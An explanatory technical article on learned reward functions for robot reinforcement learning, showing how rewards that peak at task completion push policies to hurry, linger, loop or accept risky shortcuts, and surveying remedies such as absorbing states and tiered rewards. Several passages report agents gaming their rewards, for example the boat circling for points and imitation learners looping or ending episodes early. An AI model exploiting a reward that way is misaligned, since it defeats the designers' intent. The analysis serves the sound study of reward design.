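# Learned rewards that peak at task completion: why they push policies to hurry or take shortcuts, and what counters it

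## How a learned reward comes to be highest at the finished task

A learned reward function is a model, usually a neural network, that scores how well a machine is doing at a task. Developers fit it to data because writing the score by hand is hard. The data may be photographs of finished work, recordings of people doing the task, or human judgments of which of two attempts went better. These models tend to give their highest score to situations in which the task looks finished. That is often what people want, but a machine trained on the score learns whatever behavior raises it. Depending on design choices, the machine can learn to work faster than its human teachers, skip a precaution that no camera shows, stop at something that only looks like a finished job, or hover just short of the end.

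### The basic terms, with a cup and a shelf

In reinforcement learning, a machine improves by trial and error. For example, a robot arm might have to move a cup from a table to a shelf. At each time step it has a camera image and readings from its joints, which together describe the state. It then takes an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. It picks the action using a rule called the policy, usually a neural network, which training adjusts. After each action it receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one whole attempt, starting with the cup on the table.

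Training does not push the policy toward the largest next reward. It pushes it toward the largest return, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually counting less. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard form:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifty steps from now counts as about 0.61.

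Some states, called terminal states, end the episode, and no reward comes after them. In the cup task, the designer might end the episode once the cup is standing on the shelf or if it is in pieces on the floor.

The last term, the value function, is the return that a policy can expect from a given state onward. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 when a cup is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. When it is holding the cup firmly a hand's width from the shelf, it has earned nothing yet, but the value of that state is high because the reward is close and likely. Much of the trouble with learned rewards arises because developers often use a score for how close the task is to completion as a reward, even though such a score resembles a value.

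Learning the reward helps because a hand-written rule for the cup task needs the cup's location, which a camera image does not directly provide. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists the workarounds that earlier robot projects had needed: thermal cameras to follow liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to sense whether a door had moved. A person can easily see from a photograph that the cup is on the shelf. There are three main ways to turn that kind of human knowledge into a reward, and each puts the peak at completion for a slightly different reason.

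### Success classifiers

The most direct route starts from pictures of outcomes. Singh and colleagues used it to teach a robot to put a book on a bookshelf, among other tasks. The user supplies images sₙ with labels yₙ, 1 if the image shows the finished task and 0 if it does not. A network g, the success classifier, then learns to predict the label. Training minimises the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label:

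Σₙ −[yₙ log g(sₙ) + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − g(sₙ))]

After training, g(s) estimates the probability that an image shows success. The peak comes from the labels, since finished images are labeled 1, the highest possible value.

Developers differ in how they turn that probability into a reward. Singh and colleagues take its logarithm, as does *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots. A probability of 1 gives a reward of 0, 0.5 gives about −0.69, and 0.01 gives about −4.6, so the highest possible reward is 0 and all others are negative. The logarithm often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, so the robot gets some guidance along the way even though nobody labelled an image as half finished.

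Other methods convert the probability to a yes or no. Luo and colleagues, whose robots assembled computer parts and flipped objects in a pan, give a positive reward on completion and zero otherwise. The training method *PAKT* (2026) gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. It uses a separate classifier for each of its four assembly tasks because success looks so different from one task to the next.

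These classifiers receive a view of the outcome, which may look the same whether the robot lifted the cup carefully or scraped it along the wall on the way up. Singh and colleagues see the freedom this leaves the robot as a merit. They argue that showing a robot how to do a task defeats a central purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let the robot discover how to do it for itself.

### Progress models

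A yes-or-no reward leaves the robot without feedback for most of an attempt. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts detecting success with the harder task of estimating progress, which requires a model to place the current image within a longer task. When a robot has to pick up several cups, for example, picking up the second looks much like picking up the first, even though the robot is further along.

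A progress model gives each moment a score, typically from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. Asking people to score every frame of every video would cost a fortune, so most developers use the clock. According to the survey, the most common automatic method treats later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to completion. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, give the label as

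yₜ = (t − t₀) / (t_S − t₀)

where t₀ is the time at which the relevant part of the demonstration begins and t_S the time at which the task is complete. If a person takes ten seconds to shelve the cup, the frame at four seconds gets 0.4 and the last frame gets 1. No one has judged whether the job was really 40 per cent done at that point. The method scales well for the same reason: Nie and colleagues first trained their model on about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and videos of human hands at work.

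The position of the peak depends on where the video stops. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) labels frame t of a video with T frames as t/T, so the last frame gets the highest label, 1. It draws on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, and in some sources the operator had let the recording run for several frames after the task was over, which would have put the highest label too late. Liang and colleagues therefore checked ten recordings from each source to find out when the task ended.

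Some methods space the labels unevenly over the course of a task but still give the finished task the highest one. *SARM* (2025), a method for long jobs such as folding T-shirts, divides the task into stages because, with labels based only on elapsed time, the same flattened shirt could be labeled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. *DenseReward* (2026) trains a model to predict a number from images and text, ranging from 0.000 for a task not started or failed to 1.000 for one fully complete, and describes the phases in between as reach, grasp, lift, move and place. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes a 2021 method by Lee and colleagues in which the label decays exponentially with distance from the goal.

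People who rate progress directly also give their highest scores at the end of the task, so the peak is not an artefact of measuring progress by time. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) showed 18 people a robot making tea and asked them to score its progress from 0 to 100 as it went along. The average score at the last step was 91.5 for a flawless run and 89.0 for a run in which the robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of setting it down carefully, a difference well within chance. A separate group of 18 rated how good the same runs were, and their final averages were 95.1 for the flawless run and 62.7 for the other. Yu and colleagues consider it a strength that progress ratings stay steady through harmless mistakes. But it also means that a reward based on progress alone would hardly distinguish the two runs, even if it matched the human ratings perfectly.

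### Rewards fitted to comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to put a number on either. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a reward from such choices. Their raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better one. The reward model r̂ assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts it until the summed numbers predict the choices:

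P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σr̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σr̂ over clip 2)]

The loss is again the cross-entropy, here between this probability and the rater's choice. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the same approach is used to fine-tune ChatGPT and other language models, with a single reply in place of a clip.

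The peak comes from the raters' choices, since this formula has no term for completion. If the gripper carries the cup toward the shelf in one clip and wanders off in another, most people will pick the first, although neither cup has arrived. The reward model can fit that choice only by giving higher rewards to the steps in the preferred clip, and over thousands of comparisons the high rewards become concentrated on steps near the goal.

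Decent evidence suggests that people do choose this way. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that raters tended to reward "any progress towards passing cars", even though they were told to judge only what happened in the clip. This helped the resulting policy do better than one trained by a similar method on the game's own score. That score rises only when the player passes a car, which random driving seldom achieves. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, collected 1,812 choices from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in money earned, people still leaned toward the clip in which the van had improved its position more.

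A reward fitted to comparisons is less certain to peak at the finished task than a success classifier or a progress model, both of which peak there by construction. It does so only to the extent that raters care about getting closer to the end. If their instructions are to prefer the gentler movement, the peak may be elsewhere.

A single model can also combine these routes. The model of Liang and colleagues has three outputs. The first predicts progress, and the second predicts success, with a training label of 1 only at the last frame. The third predicts which of two videos shows the task done better.

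### Three ways to pay out the same score

A score is not yet a reward. Someone has to decide when the robot gets it, and there are three common answers. Suppose the cup takes five steps to reach the shelf and the score climbs evenly from 0 to 1. Leaving discounting aside, the rewards look like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after the step | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
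| Reward if paid at every step | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Reward if paid once, at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reward if paid as the change | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Singh and colleagues give a reward at every step, using log-probabilities where the table has positive numbers. Luo and colleagues use a yes-or-no reward, which belongs in the table's row for rewards given at the end. Lee and colleagues reward the change in closeness to the goal. Nie and colleagues reward a discounted change, γp(t+1) − p(t), where p is the progress score. They add this to a separate reward for completing the task and set the score of a terminal state to zero.

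The effect of a reward also depends on whether the episode stops at success. The rule in *PAKT* uses only the current image, so the robot collects a reward of 1 once if the episode ends at success, and again at every further step if it doesn't. Liang and colleagues use their model's success output to end the episode automatically. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, removed all variable-length episodes, because ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals part of the task.

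With the same reward model and the same peak, hurrying, waiting or neither can yield the highest return, depending on how the model's score is converted into the policy's reward. Papers often describe this conversion in a single line or in an appendix.

### Four views on what to do

Researchers have responded to the peak in four ways. One is to keep it and reward completion. Researchers who do this reason that the user wanted the task finished, and that it is better still if the policy finishes faster than people or policies that imitate them.

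Another approach keeps the progress score but bases the reward only on changes in it. A robot that stops with the cup beside the shelf then gains nothing more by staying there, and it loses what it had gained if it drops the cup.

Knox and colleagues argue that people choose between clips partly by what they expect to happen next, and that the usual formula for turning those choices into a reward wrongly counts that expectation as reward already earned. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose keeping the comparisons but fitting them with a separate term for the expected future, so that it is no longer counted as reward.

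The remaining view is that the reward needs a separate penalty for how a task is done, such as the force or speed used, because a score for completion may leave this out. Human raters cannot always provide that penalty. For example, Christiano and colleagues dropped the usual penalty on large torques for their simulated robots because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

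## What such a reward pays for: hurrying, lingering or indifference to time

Suppose the robot arm can take the cup to the shelf by two routes. The careful route takes 10 steps and keeps well clear of the other crockery. The fast route takes 6 steps and passes close to it. The robot can also stop when its progress score reaches 0.9, with the cup just above the shelf, and hold it there until the episode times out at 20 steps. Assume for now that both routes always succeed and that the progress score is accurate, rising evenly from 0 to 1.

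### Five rewards for the same task

The simplest reward is a bonus of 1 when the cup is on the shelf. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a bonus ten steps away is worth 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, and one six steps away is worth 0.95⁶ = 0.735. The robot gets no reward for waiting. Discounting alone therefore makes early completion worth more, though the developer may never have thought about speed.

A penalty on every step has the same effect without discounting. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid robot to move bags of chips from a box to a supermarket shelf. Their reward is 0 for the step that completes the task, −80 for a failure and −1 for every other step. Under this reward, the careful route has a return of −9 and the fast route −5.

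A third option is to give the robot its progress score at every step and always run the episode to step 20. The careful route collects 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5 on the way and then 1 for each of the ten remaining steps, for a total of 15.5. The fast route collects only 3.5 on the way but has fourteen steps left, for a total of 17.5, so the reward again favors hurrying.

If the episode ends at completion and nothing else changes, the careful route returns 5.5 and the fast route 3.5, because the rewards stop when the cup touches the shelf. A robot that waits at 0.9 collects 4.5 on the way up and 0.9 for each of the remaining eleven steps, for a total of 14.4. The best plan is to hover and put the cup down at step 20, which returns 14.5. Discounting does little to prevent this. Waiting one more step earns 0.9 and delays the final reward of 1 by a step, which increases the return whenever 0.9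 + γ is more than 1, so for any γ above 0.1.

The last option is to reward only the change in the score at each step. Ten increases of 0.1 add up to 1, and so do six increases of one sixth, so without discounting, the total reward doesn't depend on how long the task takes. A robot that stops at a score of 0.9 earns 0.1 less than one that finishes.

| Reward | Careful route | Fast route | Waiting at 0.9 | What pays | Failure risk the fast route can carry and still win |
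|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus at the end, γ = 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.735 | 0 | Hurrying | 18.5% |
| Step cost of 1, failure charge of 80 | −9 | −5 | −20 | Hurrying | 5% |
| Score at every step, episode runs on | 15.5 | 17.5 | 14.4 | Hurrying | 13.3% |
| Score at every step, episode ends at completion | 5.5 | 3.5 | 14.4 | Lingering | None |
| Change in score, no discounting | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Finishing, at any speed | None |

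The last column assumes that the careful route never fails and that the fast route can fail only by dropping the cup on its final step.

The indifference to time in the bottom row disappears when rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.95, the same changes in score add up to 0.76 on the careful route and 0.84 on the fast one, because early gains count for more. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which presents a progress model for high-precision robot work, warns that discounted differences encourage an agent to reach a high score quickly and then stagnate there. In the cup example, discounting does favor speed, but a robot on the careful route that stops at a score of 0.9 gets 0.70, so finishing still earns an extra 0.06. Noise in a learned score could erase that small margin. Potential-based shaping, which also discounts the new score before subtracting the old one, can remove this side effect of discounting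 if the terminal state has a score of zero.

### How much risk a faster route is worth

A preference for speed is harmless if the fast route is as safe as the careful one. If the fast route is riskier, the reward determines how much extra risk of failure the policy will accept to save time, whether or not the developer intended this.

With a bonus at the end, the fast route is worth 0.735 times its chance of success, which beats the slow route's 0.599 if that chance is above 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent. More generally, saving k steps justifies a failure risk of up to 1 − γᵏ. The size of the bonus doesn't affect this limit, since it multiplies the value of both routes, but a discount factor closer to 1 lowers it. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents in simulation and found that discount factors of 0.97 to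 0.99 worked well on all ten of their tasks. Across that range, the highest failure risk justified by saving four steps falls from 11.5 to 3.9 per cent.

The formula measures time in steps, and a robot takes many steps per second. At ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, a shortcut that saves four seconds justifies a 33 per cent risk of failure. A developer who raises the control rate without changing γ therefore makes risky shortcuts more attractive, probably without noticing.

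With a step penalty, the acceptable risk of failure is the number of steps saved divided by the failure penalty, here 4/80 or 5 per cent. Whether 80 is a heavy penalty again depends on the length of a step. The humanoid of Sala Sisó and colleagues runs at 25 control steps per second. If the reward counts each of those as a step, the failure penalty equals the penalty for 3.2 seconds of work, and saving one second justifies a 31 per cent risk. Worse, when many more than 80 steps remain, failing at once brings a smaller total penalty than finishing the job.

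Their policy is less exposed to this than it sounds, because it does not maximize the return directly. They use the return to label about 40 per cent of the recorded actions as good, count every human correction as good, and train the policy to prefer good actions. Over two rounds, the average time for a successful placement fell from 24.3 to 22.4 and then to 21.1 seconds, while the success rate rose from 32 to 42 per cent and then fell to 22 per cent, with 50 attempts each time. They attribute the final drop to the robot's own attempts crowding out the human demonstrations in the training data. That is plausible, but none of their reported comparisons varies the penalties for each step and for failure, so a learned preference for risky speed could also have contributed.

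The peak at completion also had a side effect on the same robot. Before refinement, it had restocked up to four bags in a row without a manual reset. After either round of refinement, it managed only one. The value function assigned a higher value to the finished placement than to the poses on the way back to the box, so the training labels discouraged the return trip. The policy learned to place a bag and stay there. Sala Sisó and colleagues eventually commanded the robot back to its starting pose themselves.

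All these thresholds assume that failure lowers the return. If the robot sometimes chips the cup on the fast route but still leaves it standing on the shelf, the damage lowers none of the five returns. The fast route then has the higher return under the first three rewards, however often the cup is chipped, and under the last one the robot has no reason to avoid that route.

A learning algorithm can also misjudge a risk that the reward reflects correctly. RiskyPath, one of the very small diagnostic tasks in *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), offers a safe two-step route to a goal worth 1. A one-step shortcut reaches the same goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100, for an average of −49.5. Some methods for inferring rewards from demonstrations assume that the demonstrator can reliably follow almost any chosen path. Such a method may rate the shortcut above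 the safe route under this reward, because the shortcut reaches the goal sooner when it succeeds.

*Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a related error in contrastive reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to reach goals by learning which later states tend to follow from an action. A failure ends the episode early, so later states are missing. A method that uses only the relative frequency of the remaining states overestimates the chance of reaching the goal. The paper's correction also accounts for how much of the episode remains after each action. In simulated navigation and walking tasks, this improved both survival and goal-reaching.

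### Why the sign matters when an episode can end

The two middle rows of the table use the same score, and the only difference is when the episode stops. The reason is a bit of algebra. Add a constant c to the reward at every step of an episode that lasts T steps, and the return changes by

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

If every episode has the same length, the constant c adds the same total to every policy's return, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. If the policy can influence the episode length T, a positive c favors long episodes and a negative c favors short ones. A learned score has no natural zero point, so its constant is often an arbitrary result of the formula.

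Researchers have studied this most closely in adversarial imitation learning. In this approach a network called the discriminator looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they come from an expert's demonstrations and not from the policy in training. The policy earns more for steps that look like the expert's. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, from 2016. Developers commonly turn D into a reward in one of three ways:

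- −log(1 − D), which is always positive
- log D, which is always negative
- log D − log(1 − D), which can have either sign

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these methods assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends, often without anyone choosing to. If the rewards during the episode are positive, the policy learns to put off the end so that it keeps collecting them, and if they are negative, it learns to end the episode quickly to avoid more of them. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the first tendency survival bias and the second termination bias.

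Kostrikov and colleagues work through an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. The step back earns almost no reward because the discriminator classifies it as non-expert, but the detour lets the policy repeat the expert's move from state 1 to state 2. With the always-positive reward, that move earns about 0.30 each time and the final step to the goal about 0.48. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path is worth 0.77 and the detour 1.06, so a policy can earn more by looping than by following the expert's path.

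Jena and colleagues generalize this. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and zero for any other. A policy could follow the expert until one step before the end, then alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. This earns at least as much as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for γ of about 0.618 or more. Nearly all values used in practice are higher. At γ = 0.95, alternating earns almost ten times as much as taking the last step.

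In some tasks, survival bias alone can produce behavior that looks skilled. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it with a discriminator that had learned nothing and returned 0.5 at every step, which made the reward a positive constant. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score, more than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. It learned a fair amount of hopping because it collected more reward the longer it stayed upright.

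The same formula failed on tasks that end when the goal is reached. In two simulated tasks, a robot arm had to either reach a given block as fast as possible or push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward and the usual reward of zero after the episode ended, the policy completely failed to learn the demonstrated behavior.

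Freire and colleagues turned this into a quick test with two tasks that share a layout. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. Each step is worth +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. An algorithm with a built-in bias will do well on one task and badly on the other. Of the three GAIL implementations they tried, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. Results reported for "GAIL" on tasks of variable length may therefore mostly reflect which reward sign the programmers chose.

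### A reward for the state after the end

The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to stop treating the end as worth zero. After the last real step, the agent enters an absorbing state, an artificial state that it can never leave. An extra number in the state description marks it, 1 for absorbing and 0 for everything else. The discriminator sees this state in both the expert's episodes and the policy's, and learns a reward for it as for any other. The return from the final step T onward becomes

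r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + …

where s_a is the absorbing state. If experts usually end their episodes by reaching the goal, being in the absorbing state looks expert-like and earns a good reward. If experts hardly ever fall over, it doesn't.

The cup example shows why this works. If the finished state keeps its score of 1 at every later step, then with γ = 0.95 finishing is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, while hovering at 0.9 forever is worth 18. The robot now does better by putting the cup down soon.

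With this change, Kostrikov and colleagues' policy quickly learned both block tasks from human demonstrations, where the unmodified method had failed. The change also helped with the reward that can be either positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells a clumsy policy from an expert, so most of those rewards are negative, and without a value for the end of an episode, the policy tends to end episodes early. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* also reuses old experience, so it needs about a tenth as much interaction with the environment. This separate improvement explains some of the method's lead over GAIL on the standard walking tasks.

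The much larger study by Orsini and colleagues isolates the effect better. In five of their ten tasks, episode length varies and longer episodes go with better behavior, for example because the robot has not fallen. The always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared when an absorbing state was added. They conclude that the bias explained much of that advantage, and they call an explicit absorbing state crucial wherever episode length can vary.

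The infinite sum also has a closed form, γr(s_a)/(1 − γ), which could replace learning it step by step. Kostrikov and colleagues tried that and found it much less stable. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) made it work in a method with two fixed target rewards, one for expert data and one for the policy's own, so the value of the absorbing state is known in advance. With rewards of +1 and −1 and γ = 0.99, ending an episode in a way that no expert did incurs a penalty of about 100 at once. In the paper's toy task, a point has to reach a green area without touching a red one, and touching the red area ends the episode. An earlier method that assigned the end a value of zero did not penalize the red area enough and failed to reach the goal consistently, while the *LS-IQ* method solved the task.

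A cruder fix is to shift the reward. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large robot policy with a reward learned from demonstrations. They warn in an appendix that if rewards are positive and success ends the episode, agents have an incentive to "stay alive" and never complete the task. They therefore subtract the highest possible reward from the reward at every step, which makes all rewards negative. The method succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on five of six simulated manipulation tasks.

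In the cup example, this means subtracting 1 from the score at each step, in an episode that ends at completion. The careful route then returns −4.5, the fast route −2.5 and waiting −5.6. Each return is exactly 20 lower than it would be if the episode continued after completion, so the two designs create identical incentives. The log-probability reward of Singh and colleagues, which has a ceiling of 0, is of the same type, and all of these designs prevent lingering by making the robot hurry.

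Shifting the reward is safe only if success is the only way to end the episode. Suppose dropping the cup also ends it. A robot that drops the cup on the first step gets a score of 0, and the shift subtracts 1. Its return is therefore −1, which is better than the return from either route to the shelf.

### When failure also ends the episode

Jena and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds. In two of them, Empty and DoorKey, an episode can end early only with success. In the other three, failure can also end it early. In GoToDoor the agent should open the red door, but opening any of four doors ends the episode. In RedBlueDoors it should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift it has to cross a room to a goal, and reaching either the goal or the lava along the walls ends the episode. The table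 gives the share of successful attempts, from three training runs with 20 attempts each.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward after the end | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
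| Either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the always-positive reward, agents ran every episode to the time limit. The constant negative reward contains no information about the task, but agents trained on it solved Empty perfectly, where leaving and succeeding are the same. In GoToDoor it tended to send the agent to the nearest door, which is red one time in four, and in RedBlueDoors it never worked.

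The learned reward after the end did poorly on GoToDoor in particular. Jena and colleagues blame the single absorbing state. Every exit leads to it, so an agent that opens the wrong door collects the same rewards afterward as one that opens the right door. If those rewards make up most of the return, both doors earn nearly the same return. However, they used their own version of the method, without the reuse of old experience, and found it slow to learn, which may explain some of the deficit. If their diagnosis is right, one repair would be to give success and failure separate absorbing states, but someone would then have to tell the two apart, which the learned reward was supposed to do.

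They propose using the reward that can be positive or negative, which they call neutral. With a perfect discriminator, an expert action earns R and any other action earns −R. An agent that circles now alternates between −R and R, starting with −R, and its return never reaches that of an agent that finishes. An agent that quits early gets −R instead of R for its last action. In theory, this removes both biases without changing the environment.

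The proposal partly failed on simulated walking robots. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. On a scale where 1 is the expert's level, the always-positive reward scored between 0.91 and 1.10 on all six. The neutral reward scored about 0 on three (Ant, Hopper and Walker2d) and 0.32 on a fourth. The always-negative reward was about as bad on the same three and worse on the fourth. Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people think.

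Wang's figures suggest another explanation. On the tasks where the always-negative reward collapsed, falling over ends the episode, so a bias toward survival helps. On the other two, HalfCheetah and Reacher, episodes have a fixed length, and all eight formulas did about equally well, scoring between 1.09 and 1.11 on HalfCheetah and between 0.89 and 0.92 on Reacher. When the policy cannot change the length of an episode, the sign of the reward hardly matters, as the algebra implies. The neutral reward probably failed for the reason Kostrikov and colleagues gave, which is that rewards are mostly negative early in training and falling over stops them.

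The two remedies seem to work best together. When Orsini and colleagues used the absorbing state, the reward that could take either sign did best in every environment with machine-generated demonstrations. The always-positive reward did better with human demonstrations, but there were only two such tasks. In both, the people had stopped whenever they felt finished, while the policy always had to run for 200 steps, so no reward could have made it match their timing.

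### The case for episodes of fixed length

Some researchers would rather remove variable endings altogether. *imitation* (2022), which presents a software library for imitation learning, advises against them because they have confounded earlier evaluations. The library's documentation explains that the rule for ending an episode has to be designed by someone and contains information about the task. In MountainCar and CartPole, two standard test tasks, an algorithm can succeed by learning only the sign of the reward, a single bit. Adding an absorbing state leaves this information in place and only lets every algorithm exploit it equally. By default, the library therefore does not train GAIL and similar methods on episodes of variable length.

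In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza (2022) removed the part of the training objective that uses the expert's demonstrations, which left a network that gives the same negative reward to everything. Agents trained on this constant reward learned several maze tasks from images, including some that required a key, and did better than agents trained with the demonstrations. However, the constant-reward agents failed when lava could also end the episode. Several other constant rewards did not work in her experiments, and she can only guess why.

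Christiano and colleagues had already dealt with the leak in their work on human comparisons. In simulated robot tasks where a fall used to end the episode, they let the episode continue and replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so that play looked like one continuous episode.

Fixed-length episodes have drawbacks. According to the library's documentation, ending episodes early speeds up training by cutting out periods when the agent's actions no longer matter. Dsouza notes that it is unclear what an agent should do once it has reached the goal. On a real robot, the steps after that point also take up machine time.

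Time limits also need care. Dsouza describes a popular software package that, when an episode runs out of time, adds the estimated value of carrying on from there. The robot hovering at 0.9 then has no reason to put the cup down even on the last step, because with γ = 0.95, carrying on is worth up to 18, while finishing ends the episode with a reward of 1.

A fixed episode length also leaves the speed incentive in place. It stops a policy from gaining by delaying or forcing the end, so a constant added to the reward no longer matters. But if the reward is highest at the finished task and the robot receives it at every step, a robot that finishes at step 6 spends fourteen steps at the peak, while one that finishes at step 10 spends ten. In the cup example, the totals are 17.5 and 15.5, a difference that still justifies a 13 per cent risk of dropping the cup.

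## The view that completion is the right thing to reward and speed is a benefit

A reward that makes a robot hurry is not a defect if someone wants the job done sooner, and many roboticists do. They can cite an old principle in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, that a reward should tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. In the book's chess example, the program should earn a reward for winning and nothing for capturing pieces or holding the center, because a program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces and lose the game.

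### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known failure of this kind, in which OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route, not from progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

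A reward for crossing the finish line would have given the boat no reason to circle in the lagoon, and a discount factor below 1 would have encouraged it to finish quickly. But completion isn't the only safe thing to reward in this example. Circling kept earning points because the targets reappeared, so a reward for net progress around the course would also have stopped it. Rewarding only the finish has a drawback too, since an untrained boat may never reach the line by accident and would then get no reward to learn from.

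### Tiered Reward

Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, make the preference for early completion precise. They sort states into three tiers: obstacles, such as a broken cup; goals, such as the cup on the shelf; and background, which is everything else. Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the task. They then define what makes one policy better than another without referring to reward at all. Policy A dominates policy B if, for every step t,

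- A is at least as likely as B to have reached a goal by step t, and
- A is no more likely than B to have hit an obstacle by step t,

and the two policies differ somewhere. A policy that no other policy dominates is called Pareto-optimal. Under this definition, speed is part of good behavior from the start.

Many sensible-looking rewards fail to produce such a policy. For a small grid with a goal and some lava, Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards that ranked lava below background and background below the goal. Of these, 90.5 per cent led to dominated policies. One poor reward gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for each ordinary step and 0 for the goal, with γ = 0.9. Wandering forever then has a return of −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9, so ending quickly in the lava gives a higher return.

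Their remedy is one condition on the three rewards:

r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the return from staying in the background forever. The proof that this is enough is short. Reaching the goal at step t brings a return of

γᵗ r_goal + (1 + γ + … + γᵗ⁻¹) r_background

and one further step of delay changes this by γᵗ[r_background − (1 − γ) r_goal], which the condition makes negative. The same calculation for obstacles gives a positive number, so putting off an accident always raises the return. A policy that dominated the reward-maximizing one would therefore earn more than the maximum, which is impossible.

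The guarantee doesn't settle how much risk to accept for speed. In the cup example, neither route dominates the other, even if the fast route fails nine times in ten. Only the fast route can have delivered the cup after six steps, and only the careful route is certain to have delivered it after ten. The choice therefore depends on the reward values. If r_goal lies G above the middle term and r_obstacle lies O below it, the fast route wins when its failure risk is less than (1 − γ⁴) × G/(G + O). At γ = 0.95, that limit is always below 18.5 per cent, the figure for a plain completion bonus, and it falls to 9.3 per cent when G and O are equal.

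The method also allows intermediate stages, which may seem to go against Sutton and Barto's advice. With more than three tiers, all rewards are zero or negative, and they fall steeply with distance from the goal. One of the grids in the paper uses 0 at the goal and −0.1, −2.1, −42.1 and −842.1 in successively lower tiers. An agent gains nothing by circling in a middle tier, because every step there brings a penalty and the penalty in a higher tier is far smaller.

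These stages speed up learning. In one test, an agent that had to collect four flags in order before going to a goal learned faster with a six-tier reward than with a plain step cost. Three maze tasks with visual input gave the same result. More tiers usually helped, but in one maze, using more than five slowed learning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the rescaling of rewards to between −1 and 0, which left the upper tiers almost indistinguishable.

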